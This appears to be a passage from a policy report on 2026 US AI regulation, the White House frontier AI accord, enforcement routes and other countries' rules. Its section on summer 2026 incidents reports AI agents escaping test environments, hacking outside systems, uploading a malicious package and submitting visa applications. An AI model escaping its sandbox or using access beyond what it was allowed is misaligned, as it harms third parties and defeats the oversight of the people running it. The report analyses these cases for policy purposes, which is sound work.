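Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that the delays raised doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through. The list matters most because the funding threat depends on it. S&P Global Market Intelligence describes billions of dollars at stake, but no state can lose money this way until the list exists. The order also limits the penalty to funds that states do not need for building networks, and applies it only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviews the year's federal moves and gives no example of a state that lost money.

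The lawsuits had more visible effects. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the order had singled out. The law exempted AI that a company uses to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains the department's argument that this exemption authorised unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. Colorado temporarily agreed not to enforce the law against xAI, then replaced it on 14 May, before any court ruled on these arguments. The suit may have sped up the replacement, but legislators had been trying to rewrite the law since 2024.

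Minnesota went ahead with its law banning AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, xAI sued on free speech grounds five days before the law took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the refusal mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed the same day.

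The FTC's proposal rests on a more ambitious theory, that if a state makes a developer change a model's accurate answers to avoid discrimination, it is requiring the kind of deception that federal law forbids. Federal law would then displace the state requirement. The proposed statement describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal law. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The theory also has a factual problem, because a score that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan can be inaccurate or biased, and correcting it may make it more truthful.

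By late November, no court had ruled a state AI law invalid as a result of the task force's work or the FTC's theory. The order's main effect so far may be on legislators who want to avoid a federal lawsuit, but that effect is hard to measure.

### The trade in the June 2026 draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft was the first serious attempt to offer federal duties in exchange for preemption.

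For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, adjusting the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI, and general laws, such as those on civil rights, privacy and product liability, would still apply.

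In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as in California. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The first audit would come within a year, and later ones every six months. Auditors would check compliance with the act and assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The federal government and state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that CAISI's budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year.

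Trahan's office described the draft as "federalizing" the frontier laws of California and New York and a similar one in Illinois, which also requires audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. In California, small developers would no longer have to publish summaries of their training data, and voluntary federal standards would replace part of the state's legal requirement to mark AI-generated images, audio and video.

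It was unclear how many other laws the draft would preempt. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts would look at what a law does, whatever its wording. For example, a state ban on companion chatbots producing sexual content for children applies to a product already in use, but if an operator could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the ban as regulating development. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the 2012 pig case, when it held that a ban on sales in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted Texas's AI act and Colorado's new law on automated decisions, though Trahan's office said that laws on the use of AI would remain in force. If Bullock is right, applicants in Colorado would have lost their right to an explanation without gaining a federal equivalent.

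He nevertheless considered the federal duties the best proposed so far. A company can comply with California's law by publishing a vague framework, as he says xAI does, whereas under the draft the Commerce Department could set minimum standards. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors under few detailed rules, which could reward the least demanding auditor. He also cites the government's use of export controls on 12 June, eight days after the draft's release, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. A statute could have given the government a procedure to follow and Anthropic a way to contest the decision.

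But he judged the draft harmful overall as written, because it would also have blocked state laws that nobody had yet thought necessary, and AI may change a great deal in three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that the draft turned the existing state floor into a federal ceiling. The House Democrats' AI commission rejected it as inadequate, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry and labour also opposed it. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

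### From a ceiling towards a floor

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. But a court might read "new" as sparing laws already in force.

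The revised bill measures size partly by spending. It defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have been exempt from the June draft's framework duty but would fall under the July bill's. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. Other large developers would have a yearly audit.

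The bill also responds directly to the Fable episode. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable 90-day periods. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a model on such grounds in any other way.

In *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable comments from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Several of the people quoted there wanted changes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The government would have 180 days to write the main rules, so preemption on the day of enactment could leave some duties undefined for that long.

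Narrowing the bill made it easier to support, but it also reduced how much fragmentation preemption could remove. The three frontier laws are already very similar. Rules on hiring, chatbots and insurance differ far more, and the bill would not preempt most of them.

The bill went to two House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If this applied to incident reports, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline.

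The election makes another moratorium very unlikely but does not guarantee a federal standard. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support. A federal floor offers Republicans and companies less than the June draft did, because developers would have new federal duties and still have to track legislation in 50 states. The administration's growing concern about AI and cyberattacks makes a federal standard more likely. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of control but thinks a federal standard is possible.

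One possible compromise is a federal ceiling for incident reports and audits, where the states already mostly agree, and a federal floor or no preemption for everything else. This would spare a few large developers some duplicated paperwork, but a company selling hiring software in Colorado, Illinois and New York City would still face three sets of rules.

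## 2026: the White House accord and the bodies that can enforce promises

In June 2026, while Congress argued over preemption, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The review was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials worked on the details over the summer, but Forlini reported in August that they did not plan to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models qualify, what the agencies look for or whether any company has declined.

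The government also had stronger powers than voluntary review. The export controls it imposed on 12 June forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The company therefore faced a voluntary review and something close to a ban in the same month, and it had little basis for predicting when officials would choose one over the other.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Pressure for firmer rules came mostly from accidents. Developers test whether their agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can break into computers, normally on machines cut off from the outside world. That summer, several agents reached real systems. One of OpenAI's agents escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Another breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare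 breach* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, so four of the six companies that later signed the accord had caused such an incident.

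The June order could have done little to prevent these incidents. Early access helps officials judge a model that is nearly ready for release, but most of these models escaped while their developers were still testing them. Even if a company had cooperated fully with the review, its model could still have hacked a third party.

The accord came six weeks before the midterm elections. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken before the accord, from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs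 sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

### What the companies signed

Trump and the executives agreed on the accord over lunch at the White House on 29 September, working from a draft that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had circulated. The accord commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits".

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
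2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes a similar check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Banks organise their risk management in much the same way, with some staff running the controls, others checking them, and auditors reporting to the board. But bank regulators also limit how much risk a bank can take, for example by setting how much capital it must hold. The accord contains no such limit, and the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended".

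Suppose a company intends its filter to block 90% of dangerous questions about biology. An auditor sends 1,000 of them and the filter blocks 905. The filter works as intended, but the model has still answered 95 dangerous questions. The auditor would need a standard other than the company's target to judge whether 90% is good enough.

The clause on hacking is firmer because it commits companies to a result. If a company's model breaks into an outside system, the company has broken its commitment to ensure that its models don't do this, however good its procedures were.

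The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They left room for legislation, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", and added that they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required them.

Accounts differ on the document's name. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes or paraphrases most of the text, gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Basu both call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The first is probably the heading of the commitments and the second the administration's name for the agreement, since Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".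 However, Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, gives the second as the title.

Six executives signed: Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Of their companies, only xAI had not joined the 2023 White House commitments. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, though both had signed in 2023 and again in Seoul. This matters most for the regular meetings, where the six signatories may write standards that the two largest cloud providers have not agreed to follow.

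The accord had no penalties and, at first, no timetable. Trump compared it to a constitution and said he might appoint about ten people to watch over the industry.

### Supporters, critics and Congress

Supporters mostly praised the accord's flexibility. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. Narayanan's point has some merit, because methods for testing agents change quickly, and a statute that fixed one method in 2026 might soon require companies to run an obsolete test. But a law can require adversarial testing and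 leave the method to a code, as the European Union's does, so his point is a better argument against detailed statutes than against binding ones.

Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and a change to the developers' race, whose harms fall on the public. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. OpenAI's board, for instance, has had a safety and security committee since 2024.

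The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start" and that ways of addressing the risks were still under discussion. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president.

It is harder to say whether the accord forestalled a law. Trump opposed new restrictions before anyone signed it, and on the morning of the lunch he promised never to stifle AI's growth. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside the executives, told reporters that technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Both men's positions fit the deadlock explanation. But the accord also gave a president under pressure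 something to show voters five weeks before an election, when a pledge is most useful for heading off a law. It did not stop the drafting of bills, and Trahan published her revised outline in November.

### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). It first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

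A model that fills in a public form, as in the visa case, has arguably entered a technical system in an unintended way, even though it hasn't hacked anything. The accord names nobody to decide whether that counts as a violation, and neither the accord nor any federal AI statute sets a penalty for a company that fails to report one.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. Counting from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

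On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the dates did not change that. The White House then published five commitments, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The table shows evidence that an outsider would reasonably want to see, but the companies have not promised to provide it.

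| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence that a company met it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's head, staff, powers and reporting line | Whether an existing team counts, and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract, with the auditor's name and the scope of the work | Independence, access, standard, publication and completion date |
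| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A public document with dated steps | Which controls it must cover, and how far away the dates may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The written standards, and records of staff applying them | How strict the minimum is, and whether companies must share one |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | The date, the members and a summary of their conclusions | Who counts as independent, and what follows from a bad review |

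The roadmap is the easiest to check because companies have to announce it. The board review is the weakest promise because companies need only aim to hold a meeting, so one that tries and fails has still complied. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, already have a definition of independence because they trade on Nasdaq, whose rules exclude employees and most people who have recently received more than $120,000 a year from the company. But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the directors on its committee would owe their seats to him while reviewing his decisions.

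The auditor matters most, and its position is the least clear. An auditor paid by the company can still be independent, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances. But American law bars those accountants from selling many other services to the same client, and a public board inspects their work. AI auditors have no equivalent safeguards yet. California's new registry of auditors does not open until 2029, and the federal licences in the FRONTIER Act depend on Congress.

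A well-intentioned auditor can also have too little access. Even METR could not access Anthropic's unreleased models when it studied the company's research. A company might meet the December deadline while giving its auditor far less than METR received, perhaps only written policies.

Companies are to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The auditors could spend January helping to write the standards, but then they would be judging companies by rules they had helped write. There is no deadline for finishing the first audit, and no company has promised to publish one.

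### Checking the accord and the 2023 pledges

The new promises are in one respect easier to check than those of 2023. The earlier commitments had no dates, and many of their phrases, such as "significant attention" to risks, described effort. The new ones include hiring an auditor by 31 December, and whether a company has done so is a matter of fact.

But these facts are mostly about how a company organises itself. In 2023, companies also promised to publish test results, so Wang and colleagues could look for them. The 2026 signatories promised no public documents except the roadmap. The earlier pledges also covered subjects that the accord does not, including rewards for people who report flaws and labels for AI-generated images.

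A company could therefore have a safety team, an auditor, a roadmap, standards and a board committee without outsiders knowing any more about its models than before. The White House could still truthfully announce in February that all six companies had met every deadline.

If the signatories followed Wang and colleagues' advice to report after six months, they would do so by 29 March 2027. Unless they also said what they would have done without the promise, OpenAI could receive credit for convening a committee that it had set up two years earlier.

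### Deception and the Federal Trade Commission

The accord is voluntary, but a company that lies about keeping it may break general laws against deception. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices.

If a signatory announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls, but secretly owned part of the audit firm, the FTC could argue that the word "independent" misled customers. The company might reply that customers don't choose a chatbot based on its audit arrangements. The accord weakens that reply, because the signatories declared that the four layers would give their customers confidence in the technology.

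The FTC would have a harder case against a company that never hires an auditor and says nothing about it. The agency has treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, but it would have to show what the September promise led consumers to believe. Because "robust" is vague, the company could offer several readings under which it kept its promise.

The FTC also works slowly. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it seeks an order that carries penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over privacy promises that the FTC said it had broken. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the order.

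In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer and that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how the company designs its models.

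The investigation shows that the FTC considers AI safety incidents a possible consumer protection matter and can compel companies to hand over evidence, which nobody can do under the accord. It does not establish that either company deceived anyone. The investigation began before the accord existed, so it was not initially an inquiry into broken promises under it.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the task force that negotiated the December deadlines, so he may know better than most regulators what the companies meant by their promises. But he also has a reason to want the accord to look successful, and a public case against a signatory would make it look like a failure. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the technology, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball notes, not the FTC.

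### State attorneys general

States have their own laws against deception, and many of these laws allow fines for a first violation. California's general law on unfair competition permits up to $2,500 each time. If a court counted every misled subscriber as a separate violation, a false claim that reached 100,000 of them could cost up to

$2,500 × 100,000 = $250 million,

compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. Judges have wide discretion over the counting and the amount, so the real figure would probably be far lower.

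If a large developer writes its December promises into its safety framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53 for a broken promise without proving that it misled any customer. This gives a cautious company a reason to keep those promises out of the framework.

Attorneys general have already applied ordinary consumer law to AI. In 2024, when no Texas statute on AI was in force, the state settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a very low rate of serious errors. Texas alleged that this rate was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

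### Investors

Securities law protects investors, and it can apply to safety statements that never influenced a customer. In an ordinary fraud case, investors must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it acted knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. If an important falsehood appears in the documents for a company's first public sale of shares, investors can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them.

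This gives Anthropic a strong reason to be candid in the filing for its planned listing. According to Basu, the leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings protect a company because investors have little ground to complain about a danger it disclosed, but they offer less protection if the danger has already materialized. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for warning that security problems might occur when, they alleged, it had already found one and had not disclosed it.

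Courts often dismiss general claims, such as that a company is responsible, as too vague for investors to rely on. But a statement that an auditor started work on 31 December is specific enough to be proved false. The December deadlines could therefore make the accord easier to enforce in court than it was in September, at least against companies that publicly claim to have met them.

However, investors sue over their own losses, so they have no case if a broken promise endangers the public but the share price does not fall. Because OpenAI has put off its listing, it publishes far fewer of the documents these cases depend on than a listed company would.

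### People who suffer harm

A person injured by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence without showing that anyone lied. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

One well-known way to think about reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who proposed in 1947 that a precaution is required if its cost is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. To take invented figures, suppose that properly isolating a test environment costs $200,000, and that without isolation there is a 1% chance that an agent will escape and do $50 million of damage. The expected loss is

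0.01 × $50 million = $500,000,

so a developer that saved the $200,000 would be negligent. Courts rarely have numbers like these, and for a new technology the probability is mostly guesswork.

If six leading companies publicly call outside audits "critical", a court may take this as evidence that a careful developer would have one, even when the defendant is a company that never signed the accord, such as Microsoft or Amazon. Internal warnings like those the *New York Times* described would help show that a company could foresee the danger.

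Negligence law has a large gap for hacking, though. In many states people cannot recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger, so a business that loses a week's revenue to an agent's attack may get nothing unless the attack also damaged its property.

This may be one reason the class action over the Hugging Face breach relies on a different law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it against OpenAI in San Francisco. Duball, drawing on *Wired*, reports that they accuse OpenAI of violating California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers and lets owners of computers or data sue for their losses.

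Much of that act applies to people who enter a system knowingly. OpenAI could argue that no person at the company knew what its agent was doing. The plaintiffs contend that the agent's autonomy is no defence and cite SB 53. A more directly relevant California statute, AB 316, has since January 2026 barred developers from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But AB 316 does not establish that anybody had the knowledge the computer law requires, which the plaintiffs may still have to prove.

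So far the case shows only that lawyers are willing to bring such a claim. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law, which class members suffered a loss, or how a statute written for human hackers applies to an agent's conduct. The claim doesn't depend on a voluntary commitment, since the breach came before the accord. A win for the plaintiffs would do more to define a developer's duties than anything in the accord that the six companies signed.

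### Many enforcers, many rules

Each of these bodies would have to decide what the accord's vague words mean, and they could easily interpret the same promise differently. An FTC settlement might forbid a developer to call an auditor independent if the two have any other business together, while a Texas settlement might allow such business if the developer discloses it. A California jury might find that a reasonable auditor would have tested the unreleased model, while a court in another state might dismiss a similar claim because the loss was only financial.

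Settlements bind only the companies that sign them, so Pieces has to explain its error rates in Texas but its competitors do not. Settlements can also be cancelled. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write product reviews, after the Trump administration told it to reconsider orders that burden AI innovation.

Two enforcers can disagree about what counts as deception. Under the FTC's proposed policy of July 2026, a developer that changes a model's accurate answers to comply with a state discrimination law may be deceiving its users. A state attorney general could regard the unchanged answers as unlawful. Anthropic's prospectus lists uncertainty over which laws apply to harm from chatbots as a business risk. Unlike most company complaints about fragmentation, this one concerns courts and general laws more than new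 AI statutes.

This is a more direct route from voluntary commitments to fragmented rules than the one in the forestalling argument. If no statute defines an independent audit, each court or regulator that hears a dispute has to make up its own definition. Attorneys general can reduce the differences by bringing joint cases, as they often do against large companies. Congress could reduce them further by passing a statute that gives every court and regulator the same definition to start from. Such a statute would probably leave negligence and consumer protection law in place, as the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have done.

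## 2023 to 2026: voluntary and binding rules in other countries

Governments outside the United States and the European Union rely on voluntary commitments and law to very different degrees. Britain has no AI statute, and Japan has one without penalties. South Korea has a statute with small fines, which the government is not yet imposing. Companies in China must register a chatbot before the public can use it.

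| | Main duty | Who enforces it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None specific to AI; developers let the government test models by agreement | Existing regulators, under general laws | Bill promised in 2024; no timetable |
| Japan | Cooperate with the government's AI policy | A cabinet body coordinates; nobody can impose a penalty | Fully in force since September 2025 |
| South Korea | Tell users about AI and label its output; manage the risks of the largest models and of "high-impact" uses | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least a year |
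| China | Register public generative AI services and label their output | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Registration since August 2023; labelling since September 2025 |

### Britain's testing agreements and missing bill

In November 2023 the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test frontier models. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on agreements with developers. Developers were slow to give access after the Bletchley Park summit, but cooperation later improved. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirms that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models in October 2026.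 The institute can share its findings with a developer but cannot delay a launch. AI minister Kanishka Narayan could only urge companies not to release systems whose risks they cannot control.

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but no bill has followed. Parliament's human rights committee called for comprehensive AI legislation in September 2026, and the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that common international principles should come before a national law. He wants the G20 countries to agree in November 2027 on a "Manchester Compact" covering areas including human oversight, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international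 agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that there is still no timetable for a British bill.

On 6 December the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). Frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and he warned that British rules could cut the country off from technology developed there (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

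Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* cites GovAI research on that risk, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain has never had an AI statute, so one cannot explain its 7%. The difference between Britain and the EU is only 4 percentage points, and some of that may come from European competition or privacy law. Britain can also lose access to models for reasons unrelated to its own rules, as it did in June 2026, when American export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5.

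The government has not ruled out compulsion. In October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and sanction those that refused. The power would work through essential services, so if an energy company relied on a model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Earlier that month, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. The clause is narrower than a general law on frontier models, but it would let ministers demand much of what Reynolds said Britain could not require alone.

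### Japan's act without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion act in May 2025. The act created a headquarters for AI strategy, led by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet, and required it to draw up a national plan. Companies that develop or use AI must try to do so responsibly and must cooperate with government measures. If AI infringes people's rights, the government can investigate and then give guidance or advice. It cannot fine anyone under the act, though copyright, privacy and criminal law still apply.

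This is weaker than the European code of practice, which gives a company a way to meet a legal duty. It makes more sense in Japan than it might elsewhere, because Japanese ministries have long governed through non-binding requests that companies usually follow. An early test came in January 2026, when the government asked X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised images of real people. X had already announced restrictions under pressure from several countries, so it is hard to say what the Japanese request added.

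### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months after the Seoul summit, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label the AI's output. For "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions, their additional duties include risk management and human oversight.

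The act also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for responding to safety incidents. The implementing decree sets the computing threshold for these models at 10²⁶ operations, as in California, but adds other conditions. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea, so that the ministry has a contact when a developer has no office there.

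The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is one fiftieth of what California can seek for a single violation of SB 53, and too little to matter much to a leading developer. The government has said that it will impose no fines for at least the first year. For now, the act influences companies mainly by setting out what the ministry expects. It is still stronger than Japan's law, because the ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it for ignoring the order.

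### Registration and labelling in China

China began regulating algorithms in 2022, before any American company had signed a White House pledge. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The agency had registered 346 services by March 2025.

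A technical standard from 2024 shows what the assessment involves. The provider compiles at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, many of them politically sensitive, and draws at least 300 of them for a test. The model must refuse at least 95%, so with 300 questions it can answer no more than

0.05 × 300 = 15.

xAI's safety framework used almost the same cut-off, although xAI was concerned with weapons. Chinese officials and an American company thus arrived at similar tests for very different purposes. A shared method of testing does not require agreement about what is dangerous.

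Since September 2025, providers must also label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. One label is visible or audible to users, and another is hidden in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users if they find it or have other reasons to suspect that AI produced the content. American companies voluntarily promised such markings for audio and images in the 2023 White House commitments.

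China relies more on voluntary commitments for catastrophic risk. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed an industry alliance's safety commitments, which covered red-teaming and transparency. Three Chinese developers had also joined the Seoul commitments, but none had published a safety framework by December 2025. California has roughly the opposite arrangement, with binding duties on catastrophic risk and much more freedom over what a chatbot may produce. A developer operating under both would therefore face different regulatory gaps in each.

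### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The main attempt to align voluntary practices across countries began with the G7, a group of seven large democracies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct, which encourages developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly and marking AI-generated content. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched a reporting framework based on the code in February 2025.

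*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's first version, which had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies explained how they identify and manage risks, what they tell users about a system's limits, who is responsible for AI internally, and how they mark generated content. The last sections covered safety research and AI's benefits to society. Most of these subjects had already appeared in the 2023 White House commitments, so a company that signed both could reuse much of its material.

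*Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts 19 companies in the first group of responses, published in April 2025. By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations, including 35 reports from 2026. The organisations range from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft to the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 reported again in 2026.

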